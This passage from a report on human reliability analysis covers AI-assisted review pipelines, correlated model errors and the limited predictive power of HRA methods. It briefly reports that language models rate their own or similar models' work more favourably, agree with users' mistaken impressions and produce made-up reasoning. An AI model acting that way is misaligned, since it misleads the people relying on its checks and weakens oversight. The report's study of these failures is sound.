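| 2% of reviewers miss each of the easier nine-tenths, and 82% miss each of the rest | 0.0576 | 6.8% |
| Everyone finds nine-tenths of the errors and no one finds the rest | 0.09 | 10% |

The result also gives the degree of dependence *a* in the formula that Yang and Park use for THERP's dependence levels. It equals Var(*θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is also the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. An analyst can therefore convert a measured correlation into a THERP level, provided the two checkers have the same miss probability. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to low dependence, 0.14 to moderate and 0.5 to high. The middle row of the table has a correlation of 0.64, which is above the value for high dependence.

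Variation in difficulty matters most when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. Nearly all of these failures come from two inputs that most programs get wrong. Two programs fail together on 0.37 percent of inputs, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

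### Checkers of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties *θ*A and *θ*B, the same reasoning gives:

P(both miss) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

Covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, covariance is negative and the pair catches more errors than independent checkers would.

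Suppose half of the errors in the bank's memos are wrong figures and half are omissions. An AI checker misses 2 percent of the wrong figures and 38 percent of the omissions. A person misses 30 percent of the wrong figures and 10 percent of the omissions. Each misses 20 percent overall, so two checkers whose misses were independent would together miss 4 percent. If errors within each group are equally hard to catch, two such AI checkers together miss 7.2 percent, two such people miss 5 percent, and an AI checker and a person miss 2.2 percent.

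Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project without measuring it. They also warn that a different but much less reliable checker can be a worse choice than a second copy of the better one. Mixing methods does not always help when the system needs two out of three versions to be right. They consider the models more useful for explaining dependence than for predicting how much of it a particular system will have. An office would have to measure the dependence between its own checkers, for instance by planting errors.

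### Experiments with separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

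Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, sometimes from different universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They limited their conclusion to this one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience.

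Littlewood and colleagues report that three programs voting together were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. However, some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs had the same fault. They drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

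Using a different agent system did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65 percent of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems. Voting in threes lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but mainly by outvoting one unusually bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the average of 387. Voting could not remove a fault that two of the three programs shared.

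### How often AI models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 42 percent of the questions both got wrong, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 13 percent. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the figure was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random choice. The errors of 20 models that rated 1,800 pairings of resumes and job descriptions were also strongly correlated.

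This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It matters when a firm compares two models' answers to find errors. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same answer on 60 percent of those, the comparison misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the first model's errors. Random choice is also a low baseline for judging agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement depends on how many answers are possible and how attractive the wrong ones are.

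Legal questions seem to have especially attractive wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models erred independently and each was right on only 75 percent of questions, a majority vote would be right on about 98 percent.

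*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that allows for the models' accuracy. It is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree completely. Nine models acted as judges, marking answers from 39 models right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after adjustment for accuracy. For instance, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A model that checks work from a similar model is therefore likely to approve more wrong answers than a less similar model would.

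*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee described. The experiment collected rough numerical estimates from 15 small models and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random deviation of a single run. The deviations of two runs of the same model were practically uncorrelated, but the average errors of two different models correlated at between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the method of calculation. Averaging more runs therefore removes only the random deviation, and adding other models removes little of the average error.

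*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured error correlations among models choosing the better of two responses. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Nearest THERP level |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | Moderate |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | High |

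The last three models come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 other pairs, where they were only 71 percent accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

### Whether newer models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that more accurate models make more similar errors, at least relative to how often they err. Kim and colleagues found this even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found more similar errors in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement instead of errors. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, but the models' agreement with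 human readers had grown at a similar rate.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of the trend, because two models that are both right will both look wrong when the key is wrong. If 4 percent of the reference answers in a two-way choice are wrong, and two judges err independently on 4 percent of cases, each judge will appear wrong about 8 percent of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. That is not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for judges with about the same error rate. They found that changing up to 10 percent of the reference answers hardly affected the correlation among their ten open-weight judges, but those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the cases. The true correlation among the best models may therefore be lower than the measured one.

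More accurate models can make more similar errors but fewer shared ones. By the figures in the table, two of the small open-weight models would both be wrong on about 16 percent of cases, and two of the most accurate models on about 5 percent. But the second model would repeat about 60 percent of the first one's errors in the accurate pair and 47 percent in the weaker pair. An analyst who switches both the drafter and the checker to more accurate models should lower the drafter's error probability but may have to raise the checker's miss probability.

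### Four ways to combine checkers

#### A model reviewing its own work

Self-review suffers from both kinds of dependence. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a common cause of errors in both the work and the review, and having produced the work also changes how the model judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten leading models often rated the same work more favorably when it appeared to be their own, especially just after they had produced it.

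*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. In THERP's terms, this is a dependence of about 0.65, between high and complete. The models often had the ability to correct their own errors but did not use it. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models that write out their reasoning check themselves more, which leaves less for a separate self-review to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. In one family of reasoning models, 96 percent of answers already contained phrases such as "let me check". Self-review improved results less than review by any other model, and models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve their own wrong answers.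 Self-review can also do harm. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that decided for themselves when to revise usually spoiled more answers than they fixed.

An analyst should assume at least high dependence between checkers that share a model, and complete dependence for errors the model makes every time. Swain and Guttmann are just as cautious about people who check their own work.

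#### A second model reviewing the first

A model from another family is usually a better checker. Lu and colleagues found that reviews helped less as the solver and the checker became more alike. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent.

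However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A small model from another company did no better than the original model. Song also had no raw output for the original model's reviews and excluded one run because its findings could not be confirmed as genuine.

The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest high dependence between two leading models, even from different companies. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07, close to THERP's level for low dependence. By their figures, the small model would repeat about 43 percent of the leading model's errors, and a second leading model would repeat about 48 percent. But the small model would also disagree with a third of the leading model's correct answers, compared with 6 percent for the second leading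 model. For most offices, those false alarms would probably outweigh the benefit of catching a few more errors.

#### Two people who consult the same AI

Two people who ask the same AI before answering share a source, even if they never talk to each other. Easterling's formula for common causes gives a rough estimate of the effect, with "the AI is right" and "the AI is wrong" as the two conditions. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5 percent of questions, and each person accepts its wrong answers two-thirds of the time, the rate at which physicians missed errors in drafted replies to patients. Suppose also that each person errs on 1 percent of the questions the AI gets right.

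Each person is then wrong on 4.3 percent of questions. Both are wrong on 0.05 × (2/3)² + 0.95 × 0.01², or 2.2 percent, which is 12 times the rate under independence. The degree of dependence is 0.5, which is THERP's high level. It would be higher if some of the AI's errors were more convincing than others. These results are calculated from assumed rates, not measured from people working in pairs.

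Giving each reviewer a different AI may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 the paper gives as usual for human forecasters. The correlation may be higher in forecasting than in other work, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too. At the bank, it would make more sense for one of the two reviewers to work from the accounts without an AI.

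#### A person and an AI working separately

If neither checker sees the other's answer, their errors can be correlated only through common causes. When Xu and colleagues tested people without help, the AI was wrong on 31 percent of the questions and the majority of people were wrong on 50 percent. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 16 percent of the questions, but both were wrong on 22 percent.

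About half of the excess came from differences among the eight sets of questions, such as academic problems that nearly everyone got wrong. Even if people and the AI had failed independently within each set, both would have been wrong on 19 percent of the questions. The degree of dependence is about 0.4 if the person checks the AI and 0.2 if the AI checks the person, both between THERP's moderate and high levels. A trained analyst with the borrower's accounts might share fewer errors with an AI.

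People and AI can also fail on the same technical point. Comparing angles under limited precision caused failures in the students' anti-missile programs in 1986 and in some of the AI-written ones in 2026. The bank could have an analyst and a model each extract the debt figure from the accounts, and have software flag any difference. This would catch most slips, because two independent slips rarely produce the same wrong number, but it would miss the error if both the analyst and the model had learned not to count a lease as debt.

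## Attempts to extend the methods to people working with AI

Analysts have extended HRA from nuclear plants to other industries, and several recent papers propose ways to include AI. Most of this work offers new categories or diagrams, and little of it calculates error probabilities from observed errors.

### Petroleum

Norwegian researchers adapted SPAR-H to the oil and gas industry, where operators also work in control rooms, and called the new method Petro-HRA. According to *The Petro-HRA Project*, a page from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), they chose SPAR-H because a 2012 review by Gould, Ringstad and van de Merwe had found it the most promising method for analyzing how operators respond to emergencies.

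During the project, Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, interviewed consultants who had used SPAR-H in the industry and read their reports. Many of the problems they identified have little to do with oil:

- **Overlapping PSFs.** SPAR-H counts time pressure under stress as well as under available time. In an earlier study, analysts' ratings of the two PSFs had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis, so some analysts were probably counting the same problem twice. Laumann and Rasmussen proposed limiting stress to the fear of harm or of damage to one's standing.
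- **Experience measured in months.** SPAR-H rates experience as low if it is under six months. Laumann and Rasmussen preferred to count how often someone has done or practiced the task, because research links that more closely to performance.
- **Unused procedures.** A missing procedure multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 50, but failing to use an existing one falls under poor work processes, with a much smaller multiplier. The operator works without written guidance in both cases.

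The last problem would also arise at a bank, where SPAR-H's rules would assign a far higher error probability to a reviewer with no checklist than to one who has a checklist but doesn't use it.

Laumann and Rasmussen also suggested new multipliers, such as 50 instead of 10 for extreme time pressure. They had no error counts from petroleum operators, and took the multipliers from THERP and other published research. They recommended that experts set the final values. *Adapting Human Reliability Analysis from Nuclear Power to Oil and Gas Applications* adds that existing methods may not be sensitive enough to the industry's extensive use of digital controls. Even moving from one kind of control room to another therefore required new definitions and more expert judgment, and an office differs from both kinds.

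### Healthcare

HRA is less common in healthcare, where its users often leave out the probabilities. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, explain that many HRA users in various industries now focus on describing errors because probability estimates are so uncertain and take so much work.

Researchers have applied SHERPA, a method from the 1980s, to anesthesia and to prescribing and giving drugs. The analyst breaks a task into steps and checks each one against a standard list of possible errors. For every credible error, the analyst records the consequences, the relevant performance shaping factors (PSFs) and possible remedies. An adaptation called OCHRA classifies errors in surgical technique. *The application of human reliability analysis to three critical care procedures* (Reddy, Byrne and colleagues, 2020) applied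 HRA to intensive care.

SHERPA's list includes five ways a check can fail. A person may omit it, leave it incomplete, do it too early or too late, do the right check on the wrong object, or do the wrong check on the right object. A bank analyst who carefully compares a draft with the model's extracted figures but never opens the borrower's accounts does the right check on the wrong object. This part of the method needs no adaptation for AI because it describes what the reviewer does.

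*On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare* (Sujan, Embrey and Huang, 2020) recommends involving clinicians and patients in the analysis, and calls for rigorous evaluation of whether HRA is worth its cost.

### Putting AI into existing PSFs

The simplest extension is to treat AI as one more working condition. Skogstad and colleagues suggest several PSFs that could include it. SPAR-H's ergonomics PSF already covers inadequate software. A confusing AI could also count as added complexity, and poor preparation for using it could count as low experience or training. If analysts come to see the AI as more like a colleague, they could use Petro-HRA's teamwork PSF.

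The choice would greatly affect the result. Suppose an analyst at the bank often misunderstands what the model's output means. Under SPAR-H, attributing the problem to high complexity would raise the diagnosis error probability from 0.01 to 0.05, attributing it to low experience would raise it to 0.1, and attributing it to a misleading interface would raise it to 0.5. People who agree about the problem could therefore give estimates that differ by up to a factor of ten.

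Skogstad and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these methods did not set the values with AI in mind, and say they would prefer new task types and PSFs. They also point to indirect effects, such as a loss of status when technology takes over part of a profession, but do not estimate them. They consider AI much easier to include in an analysis of a past event, because the analyst already knows what every system did.

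### Error-forcing contexts

Michael Hildebrandt, a researcher at IFE, makes a more detailed proposal. The Nuclear AI Wiki summarizes his six 2026 reports on AI agents in nuclear plants, and its *Report 5* covers HRA. Hildebrandt applies three methods to operators who receive advice from an AI. The wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* explains that the analyst would use ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to estimate the probabilities.

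ATHEANA's central concept is the **error-forcing context**, a combination of plant conditions, procedures and human factors that makes an unsafe action look reasonable, or even correct. Most competent people in the operator's position might take the same action, so the error is not a random slip.

The wiki's *ATHEANA* page gives several reasons why wrong but plausible AI advice can help create such a context. The advice seems authoritative and may come with detailed, fluent reasoning, even when the model has made that reasoning up. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a model may confirm an operator's mistaken first impression. The likely result is an error of commission.

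Suppose a borrower has just sold a building, so the bank analyst expects the borrower's debt to have fallen. The borrower lists a large new lease only in a footnote. The model misses the footnote, reports lower debt and explains that the sale paid off a loan. The figure and the explanation both match what the analyst expected, so nothing prompts the analyst to look further.

To find cases like this, the analyst would ask what could lead the AI to give wrong advice, how that advice would fit with what people expect, and what would stop them from recognizing the error. The search helps estimate dependence because it identifies conditions that make both the AI's error and the reviewer's miss more likely. An average miss probability would be too low for those cases. However, the bank could not use ATHEANA to find out how often borrowers hide leases in footnotes, and would have to count those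 cases itself.

### New failure modes

For the second stage, the wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* page assigns four failure modes to the method's cognitive functions. The examples from the bank are hypothetical.

| Function | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alert fatigue | After many trivial warnings, the analyst ignores an important one |
| Understanding | Mode confusion | The analyst thinks the model has read the footnotes, but it received only the balance sheet |
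| Decision-making | Automation bias | The analyst accepts the model's classification of a loan without checking it |
| Teamwork | Reconciliation failure | The analyst and the model disagree, and the analyst picks one answer without finding out why |

These categories are useful because they lead to different remedies. Fewer warnings would reduce alert fatigue, for example, but would not show the analyst which documents the model had read.

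Hildebrandt argues that IDHEAS-ECA is the easiest of the three methods to extend because its teamwork function already covers interaction within a crew. In the NRC's current version, however, that function covers only coordination between separate teams, so the advantage is doubtful. An analyst's exchange with a model seems closer to discussion within a team. Reconciliation failure would then belong under understanding or decision-making, and whoever applies the method would have to avoid counting it again as automation bias.

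### New PSFs and branches

The wiki's *SPAR-H* page proposes two new multipliers for estimating probabilities, one for the AI's reliability on the type of task and one for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. The wiki's *PSA Integration* page adds branches to the event tree for whether the AI's advice is right and whether the operator follows it.

Suppose the bank's model gives wrong advice on 5 percent of memos. The analyst follows 60 percent of the wrong advice and overrides 2 percent of the right advice.

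| Advice | Analyst's response | Result | Share of memos |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Follows | Right | 93.1% |
| Right | Overrides | Wrong | 1.9% |
| Wrong | Follows | Wrong | 3.0% |
| Wrong | Overrides | Right | 2.0% |

In total, 4.9 percent of memos are wrong. The calculation is the same as for a check that sometimes spoils correct work, so the branches require no new mathematics. But they omit the case in which the analyst rejects wrong advice and then chooses another wrong answer. If that happens in a fifth of the cases in the last row, the total rises to 5.3 percent, slightly worse than if the bank had accepted all of the model's advice.

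The branches also show why a multiplier for AI reliability is a poor substitute. If the model's error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent and the analyst behaved as before, the share of wrong memos would fall only from 4.9 to 2.6 percent, because the analyst would still override some right advice. A multiplier would average the cases where the AI is right with those where it is wrong. Using both the multiplier and the branches would count the AI's errors twice. Similarly, the wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* page lists following incorrect advice and failing to detect made-up information as separate human failure events, although one mistake can be both.

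Hildebrandt identifies a further problem with SPAR-H. Its five levels of dependence relate an action to the success or failure of the one before it, but with an AI adviser, the probability of an error also depends on whether the AI's advice was correct and how the operator responded to it.

For example, an analyst may approve a wrong debt figure during extraction. If the model later flags the figure as possibly wrong, the analyst may dismiss the warning because it contradicts their earlier decision. An analyst who had not seen the figure before might take the same warning seriously.

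Three conditions with two possibilities each give eight combinations. An ordinary event tree can represent them, unlike SPAR-H's dependence levels, but finding the eight probabilities is harder.

All of Hildebrandt's values are illustrative. As of April 2026, he knew of no data on the errors of nuclear operators who use language models as advisers, and he considers simulator studies essential before anyone relies on such estimates. He found that most of the uncertainty came from how often the AI is right and how often people follow it without checking.

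Until better data exist, Hildebrandt suggests using pessimistic values and seeing whether the AI still helps. Suppose the bank assumes that the model is wrong on 10 percent of memos, that analysts miss 67 percent of those errors, and that they spoil 2 percent of correct drafts. About 8.5 percent of memos would then be wrong. If analysts working without AI have a higher error rate, the bank can expect the AI to help. If their error rate is lower, the test is inconclusive, because the assumptions may be too pessimistic. The bank needs to include the spoiled drafts because automation bias and AI reliability alone do not account for people who reject good advice.

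### Whether AI needs new categories

Researchers at IFE disagree about how much HRA needs to be extended. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that it needs little extension, because AI may not add any failure modes that automation had not already introduced. It also argues that the person's role is what matters for HRA, and that a method that starts from the person can still analyze that role whatever technology is involved.

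This argument is reasonable for categories, since people relied too heavily on automation long before language models, and all four failure modes in Hildebrandt's table could occur with an older system. It is less convincing for probabilities. A reviewer may need different skills to notice an invented legal case than to notice a failed sensor, so a miss probability measured for one may not apply to the other.

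Bye distinguishes language models from other software. Developers may be satisfied with a model that answers correctly 94 percent of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Bye also separates systems that affect a plant in real time from those that engineers use offline, where people have more time to consider the consequences. Most office work is closer to offline use. A credit memo can wait an hour for a proper check, although the analyst may not have time to do one.

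### Analyzing the person and the machine together

Some system safety methods calculate a single reliability for a person and an automated system together. They treat the two as components in series, where both must work, or in parallel, where one is enough. If a person is right 90 percent of the time and a machine 95 percent, and their errors are independent, the combined reliability is 85.5 percent in series and 99.5 percent in parallel. A person reviewing the machine's output fits neither arrangement, because they can correct its errors but can also miss them or introduce errors into correct work.

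In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri (2026) set out to study conflict between people and automated systems, using the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 as their case. A faulty sensor led the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots cut the power to the system that adjusts the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust it by hand. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again. Although MCAS was conventional software, people working with language models face the same basic problem of recognizing and overriding a wrong automatic action.

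Jafarli and Al-Douri used a method called Phoenix to divide the crew's response into five tasks. They identified eight human failure events and used Bayesian networks to connect them to causes such as poor training and distraction. For the task of holding the control column, high stress and reduced attention raised the probability of incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

Jafarli and Al-Douri calculated the probabilities of the crew's errors from base rates and multipliers in earlier work by Levine, not from pilots' records. The highest probability was for adjusting the tail by hand, which the crew failed to do, and the lowest were for two tasks the crew completed. This match is weak support for the method, because they built the model from reports of the same accident. They did not calculate probabilities for the failure modes of AI systems, which they left to future work.

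Research on ships with remote supervisors covers the machine more fully in the analysis. In *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019), Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh present a method called H-SIA and apply it to a collision scenario. The analyst first diagrams the main events, including those that involve the ship's software or operators on shore. The analyst then breaks down each side's tasks in parallel and marks where one side's task depends on the other's. This shows how a failure can spread from the software to the operator or from the operator to the software. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the approach to remotely operated vehicles.

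The bank could do the same for its model and its analyst. The model's task might be to record the page on which it found each figure, and the analyst's might be to open that page. If the model left out a page number, the analyst's check would be harder, and a list of the analyst's tasks alone might not show why. Marking these connections does not require error probabilities, so the bank could start with this method before it had any data.

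### The missing data

The table compares what the main extensions add with the data an analyst would still need to estimate failure rates in a mixed pipeline.

| Extension | What it adds | Data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to SPAR-H (Laumann and Rasmussen) | Clearer PSFs for another industry | Error rates under each condition |
| SHERPA in healthcare (Sujan and colleagues) | A standard list of errors, including failed checks | How often each error occurs |
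| AI advisers in nuclear plants (Nuclear AI Wiki) | AI-related PSFs, failure modes and branches | How often people follow wrong advice and override right advice |
| Flight 302 (Jafarli and Al-Douri) | Causes of crew errors when automation fails | Failure rates for the automation, and error rates for its users |
| H-SIA (*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*) | Links between human and machine tasks | How often a failure spreads across each link |

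None of this work applies HRA to an office, legal or software pipeline in which an AI does some of the steps, and the healthcare applications do not involve AI. The closest is Stein's analysis of people who use AI to review safety documents, which describes how they may fail but does not estimate probabilities. Stein recommends five controls, including having people do some reviews without AI to keep their skills. At the bank, this would also provide the error rate without AI that Hildebrandt's pessimistic test requires.

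Tests of AI systems working without people cannot supply the missing figures. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* (2026) tested agents on a 26-step procedure for restarting a nuclear reactor, with 100 trials for each design. A team of agents reached 78.46 percent completion and a single agent reached 66.12 percent. The percentage of successful trials out of 100 would be a whole number, so these figures must measure something else, and an analyst could not use them as the probability of finishing the procedure. They also don't measure whether an operator would have caught the errors.

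Researchers quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Some of the medical experiments on human checking already used this design, so estimates for the new branches are easier to find in medicine than in nuclear power.

The bank would collect the data very slowly from normal work. Suppose 5 percent of its memos contain a wrong figure that the analyst has already approved, and the model gives wrong advice on 2 percent. If these errors are independent, both occur in 1 memo in 1,000, so the bank would need about 50,000 memos to observe 50 of them. It could instead prepare 200 test drafts, 50 for each combination of a right or wrong earlier figure and right or wrong advice, and record whether the analyst follows the advice and whether the final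 memo is correct.

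## Whether the methods predict anything: tests, criticisms and replies

Attempts to extend HRA to AI inherit the weaknesses of the original methods, so it matters how well those methods work for the human operators they were designed for. Analysts who apply them to the same task may estimate different error rates, or may agree on a rate that doesn't match how often people make the error.

### The Ispra exercise

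In the 1980s, the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, asked 15 teams from 11 countries to analyze the same two cases at a German nuclear plant. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes both. One was a routine equipment test, during which staff might cause a fault or overlook one. The other was an emergency that operators had to diagnose and correct.

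Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, explain how the organizers narrowed the first case in three phases:

1. Each team used its own method. The teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results.
2. Every team analyzed the same two errors, mainly with THERP and with SLIM, which relies on expert judgment. The probabilities still varied widely.
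3. The organizers supplied the whole analysis except the final number, the probability that staff would fail to notice a valve that had not closed. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably, partly because teams used different THERP tables or different rows of the same table.

Many estimates still differed by several orders of magnitude after the organizers removed differences in how teams modeled the work. THERP and SLIM often agreed, but some teams had used THERP's figures to calibrate SLIM, so the agreement was not independent confirmation. The analyses that divided tasks most finely tended to miss the most important errors, which supports the case against splitting tasks too far. Nobody had measured how often staff made these errors, so the exercise could not show which team's estimates were most accurate.

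### Comparisons with known error rates

Barry Kirwan's test in the 1990s gave more favorable results. Kirwan chose 30 tasks with known error rates, nearly all observed in plants or simulators, and had 30 experienced analysts estimate the rates without seeing them. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear industry. Boring and colleagues report that 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. About 77 percent of the analysts gave estimates that correlated significantly with the true rates.

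A factor of ten is a wide margin. An estimate that 2 percent of the bank's memos were wrong would pass this test whether the true figure was 0.2 or 20 percent. Someone who answered 1 percent every time would pass on every task with a true rate between 0.1 and 10 percent. The correlations are better evidence, because giving the same answer every time would produce no correlation. However, the analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy, and the tasks excluded diagnosis and problem-solving, which are a large part of reviewing a memo.

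Zimolong compared estimates with the performance of 48 people who ran a simulated factory. They failed to stop a machine in time for maintenance at a rate of 0.029. SLIM gave 0.037, and THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment for working conditions. These are good estimates of the overall rate. But when judges ranked the 12 versions of the task by difficulty, their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the actual one. They expected the number of simultaneous tasks to matter most, but motivation and the maintenance schedule mattered more. The judges had no experience with HRA, so this is weak evidence about professional analysts. It does show that an estimate of the overall error rate can be good even when the judges poorly understand what causes the errors.

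Maguire tested HEART outside the nuclear industry, on aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering. The estimates were within a factor of ten of rates derived from US Army safety records. Maguire had to adjust those records for unreported errors, so the result depends partly on the adjustment.

### Predictions for simulator crews

The largest test appears in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how fourteen licensed crews would handle emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analyzed their performance had not seen the predictions.

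Crews faced two kinds of emergency, each with an easy and a complex version. In one, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. Every crew did this in the easy version. In the complex version, some of the radiation indicators had failed, and 7 of 14 crews did not isolate the generator in time.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew had to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", releasing hot water from its cooling system and pumping in cold water. In the complex version, two of the three water level readings were wrong, which hid the signal to begin. Seven of ten crews had not started bleed and feed when the generators ran dry.

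Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the remaining predictions differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the burst tube and ten or slightly more for the loss of water. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a gap of nearly three orders of magnitude between calculated and experimental results, and attributes differences among analysts to unclear guidance. No method was consistently high or low, so a bank could not assume that any one method would give conservative estimates.

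Many predictions were too low for the hardest events. One team gave a failure probability of 0.025 for an event in which every crew failed. The team had assumed that crews would need no further diagnosis once they had opened the right procedure, but crews kept having to interpret the situation as they worked through the steps. An analyst would make the same mistake by assuming that a reviewer with a checklist has nothing left to work out.

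As a group, the analysts mostly assigned higher probabilities to harder events, but many individual analysts ranked the events wrongly or gave similar probabilities to events of very different difficulty. Some described the crews' difficulties correctly but did not raise their estimates to reflect them.

The study also provided a rare test of dependence. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late to keep the generators from running dry still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams had used THERP's dependence model, whose percentages have little empirical basis, and predicted a much higher probability of a second failure than this result suggests. One team's estimate of 0.312 was above the range consistent with seven successes. The model did not allow for new information reaching the crews as conditions changed. Similarly, a bank analyst who has missed an error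 may find it after a question from the credit committee, even if rereading the memo would not have helped.

The results for easy events are much less informative. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so very different predictions would all fit the result.

### Several teams using the same method

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed a gap in the Halden study, which rarely had more than one team using the same method. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams per method. The teams visited an American plant, watched a crew in its simulator and interviewed trainers before making their predictions. Four crews then took part in the test.

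| Task | Crews that failed | Predictions |
|---|---:|---|
| Protecting the reactor coolant pumps after a loss of cooling | 4 of 4 | Too low with every method except ASEP |
| Isolating a leaking steam generator in a complex emergency | 3 of 4 | Several too low |
| Starting bleed and feed | 0 of 4 | Differed by a factor of 10 to 30 |
| Isolating a leaking steam generator in a standard emergency | 0 of 3 | Differed by a factor of about 1,000 |

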